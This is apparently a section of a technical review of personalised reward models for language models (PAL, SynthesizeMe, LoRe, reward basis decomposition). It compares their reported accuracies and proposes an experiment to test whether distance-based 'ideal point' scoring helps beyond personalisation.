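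PAL-B had only one prototype here, so every user had the same reward function. The result shows that a small network on good features can match a large reward model, but it does not test personalisation.

Chen and colleagues used one prototype because they doubted that the data contained much disagreement. More than one person had judged 12,487 of the training pairs, and they agreed on all but 701 (94.4% agreement). They agreed on all 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test sets. It is hard to believe that people's tastes matched so completely, and the result may partly reflect how those sets were prepared.

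If two people judged each of the 12,487 pairs, even a perfect shared reward would get one of the two judgments wrong in the 5.6% of pairs where they disagreed, so its accuracy could reach about 97%. Modeling each person's ideal point could add at most three percentage points. PAL-B is wrong on nearly 30% of pairs, so most of its errors must have other causes, unless people disagree more about the pairs that only one person judged.

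Annotators were told to consider how attractive an image was and how well it matched the prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that data collected under such instructions reflects the rubric's criteria instead of people's own preferences. ImageReward, another image data set, went further by using annotators hired partly for their agreement with the researchers. The argument is plausible, and the effect it describes would bear directly on ideal points, since a rubric that tells everyone to prefer concise answers hides some people's preference for longer ones. But none of these studies compared a group given strict instructions with a group given loose ones, so the size of the effect is unknown. Annotators may also have agreed in some cases because one image was clearly better.

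Chen and colleagues created Pick-a-Filter to get disagreement between users. They divided 234 Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups and assumed that one group likes blue and dislikes red, while the other has the opposite taste. They then tinted images in some of the pairs. In half of the altered pairs, they gave the image the user originally chose the tint that the user's group likes, and in the other half, they gave the rejected image the tint that the group dislikes.

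When every pair contained a tinted image, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for one shared reward. In a shared reward the two groups' opposite choices cancel out, as they did for casual and formal answers, but within each group the tint determines every choice. The 20-point gap therefore shows how much it helps to account for who is choosing, in data where the choice depends on it. Here too there are only two opposite tastes, and no user prefers a slight tint to a strong one.

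### PAL-A against PAL-B

The appendices to the conference paper let readers roughly separate the two ideas in PAL. The table shows the Large versions' accuracy for existing users in the length-labelled summary data.

| | One prototype | Two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| PAL-A (distance) | 61.3% | 90.0% |
| PAL-B (direction) | 60.0% | 92.8% |

Using two prototypes instead of one adds 29 points for PAL-A and 33 for PAL-B. Switching from direction to distance adds about one point with one prototype, well within the variation between training runs, and loses about three points with two prototypes. Nearly all of the gain comes from separating the two groups.

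PAL-A did worse than PAL-B in most other direct comparisons. On Pick-a-Pic, PAL-A had more adjustable parameters but scored 69.3%, against 71.1% for PAL-B. In tests with invented users who agreed or disagreed with statements about art, mathematics and other interests, both versions approached 100% accuracy once they had enough prototypes and comparisons. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may take extra engineering effort.

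The largest gap is for new users in the summary data, where PAL-A's Large version stayed between 72% and 74% whether it was given 10, 20, 50 or 100 comparisons from each person. More comparisons did not help, so a lack of data is probably not the reason. About 70% of the new users preferred longer summaries, and PAL-A may have been predicting almost as if all of them did.

These results are only weak evidence against ideal points. PAL-A and PAL-B also differ in whether the ideal depends on the prompt, whether the mapping normalises its outputs, and whether prototypes are mixed before or after the mapping. PAL-A also depends heavily on its features: replacing OPT-350M with DistilBERT, which is better suited to representing whole sentences, raised the Tiny version from 52.9% to 73.0%. Finally, measuring distance from an ideal point cannot help in a test where everyone wants either the longest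 or the shortest summary.

### PAL with real chatbot users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran PAL on real people's choices between chatbot answers. They used 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM participants, all with at least five comparisons. They then selected prompts that seemed open to personal taste and answer pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. Half of the users were the test group. The typical Arena user supplied seven comparisons and the typical PRISM user 22.

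Their own method, SynthesizeMe, describes users in words. A language model generates possible reasons for each of a user's past choices, keeps the reasoning that led to the correct prediction, and uses it to write a short description of the user. A judge model then predicts the user's new choices from this description and some of their past choices. The table compares SynthesizeMe with PAL and two other personalised reward models, VPL and GPO, at two sizes of the underlying Llama model.

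| Model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| Judge without user information | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

PAL scores above the 50% that guessing would give, but far below the 92% it reached on length labels, and on PRISM it scores below VPL. PAL's Arena figures are uncertain by almost six points in either direction, so they don't establish how the personalised models rank.

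A Bradley-Terry model that ignores who is choosing beats all of them. The comparison is unfair to PAL because Ryan and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model on the unfiltered data, which gave it about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena. The filtered Arena set has only 1,338 comparisons in total. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a few comparisons per person may gain more from a large pool of other people's choices than from personal ideals. Adding SynthesizeMe's portraits to the Bradley-Terry model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error.

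### Personal weights on shared reward features

Another family of models gives each user a personal weighted sum of learned reward features. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, takes the frozen features x of a prompt and response, learns K reward directions as the columns of a matrix V, and scores responses for user u as

$$r_u(x)=x^{\top}Vw_u$$

with weights that are non-negative and add up to one, as in PAL. With a linear mapping, PAL-A's reward can be written, up to a constant for each user, as

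$$r_u(x)=-x^{\top}Mx+2x^{\top}MPw_u$$

where M defines the distance and the columns of P are the prototypes. The personal part has the same form in both models. What distance adds is a penalty, −xᵀMx, that is the same for everybody.

A model like LoRe can still represent different ideal points if its features include suitable nonlinear terms. For example, suppose Ana likes 50-word answers, Ben likes 800-word ones, and the features are length ℓ, in hundreds of words, and its square. Ana's utility, −(ℓ − 0.5)², has weights of 1 on ℓ and −1 on ℓ². Ben's, −(ℓ − 8)², has weights of 16 and −1, so only the weight on ℓ differs. If everybody penalises distance equally, personal weights on ordinary features such as ℓ are enough to give people different ideal points, provided that the shared part of the reward is curved, as −ℓ² is here.

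Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use this family to ask how much of people's reward is personal. They split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and allow both to be negative:

$$r_u(x)=x^{\top}V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

For Ana and Ben, the average weights would be 8.5 and −1, and the deviations on ℓ would be −7.5 for Ana and +7.5 for Ben. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everybody the same reward, which peaks at 425 words. The resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

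On real data, the personal deviations added nothing measurable. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country collection of choices between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The model predicted about 67% of new choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The result was the same for the people with the most comparisons, and when they removed the penalty that keeps deviations small. For 60 new users, the shared reward predicted 66.6% of choices correctly. Fitting personal deviations lowered this to 65.4% with five comparisons and 66.1% with 50. They found no reliable gain on PRISM either.

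The method does detect individual differences when they are strong enough. In simulated data where users often had opposite preferences, a single direction was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposite preferences for two groups in PRISM's real features, with 15 comparisons per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. A shortage of comparisons therefore can't fully explain the missing gain.

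This is also some evidence against large differences in ideal points, which would show up as personal deviations if the features carry the attribute. The evidence is not strong, because the planted preferences were directions rather than peaks and the frozen features may carry an attribute such as length only weakly. PRISM participants' written requests for longer or shorter answers suggest that people do differ. In Community Alignment, picking the response with more words matched people's choices only 50.8% of the time. As with hedging, that could reflect indifference, a moderate ideal or opposite preferences that cancel out.

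LoRe did worse than the pretrained reward model in these tests, with an accuracy of about 61%. Eldagla and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons. They also found an error in LoRe's published code. It formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen ones as plain text, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, and private correspondence with its developers indicated that the error had also affected their published figures.

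### An experiment that would isolate distance

To find out whether distance helps, a researcher would have to keep the features, the users and the number of parameters the same and change only the scoring rule. The algebra above makes this possible. Let f be a shared mapping whose outputs are not normalised, and let b_u be a weighted average of K prototypes in the space of those outputs. The two rules are

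$$\text{direction: } 2\,b_u\cdot f(x),\qquad \text{distance: } 2\,b_u\cdot f(x)-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$$

The two rules differ by one term, which adds no parameters. Fitting both rules with one prototype and with several would separate the benefit of using distance from the benefit of personalisation.

The responses would need to contain the same facts at perhaps six lengths, from too short for almost everyone to too long for almost everyone. Real people would compare the responses, judging some pairs twice to measure how consistent their judgments are. The study should also include an attribute that people presumably always want more of, such as accuracy. If the distance rule improved predictions for that attribute too, something other than turning points would be causing the improvement.

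How much the distance rule helps depends on how flexible f is. If f has a single output equal to length, the direction rule can't give anybody an ideal in the middle, but the distance rule can, with b_u at 0.5 for Ana and 8 for Ben. If f is a large network with several outputs, one of them can learn to approximate the squared term, which lets the direction rule represent these ideals too. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with a linear mapping, a small network and a fully trained language model, and with different amounts of data. The distance rule might help with 20 comparisons per person but make no difference with 2,000. It would then reduce the amount of data needed but not be a necessary part of the model.

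Both rules would make the same prediction on most pairs, so most comparisons would reveal little about which rule is more accurate. Suppose the rules disagree on a tenth of pairs and the distance rule is right on 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is then only two percentage points higher, and detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 2,000 random comparisons. Using only pairs on which the rules disagree reduces the number to about 200, or somewhat more if each person judges several pairs.

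A rule can also predict accurately which answer in a pair people prefer and still miss the length they like most, as happened with the straight-line rule used to train the policy. A more direct test would be to use each rule to choose the best length for each person from the full range, including lengths longer than any in the training data, and then ask that person which of the two answers they prefer.
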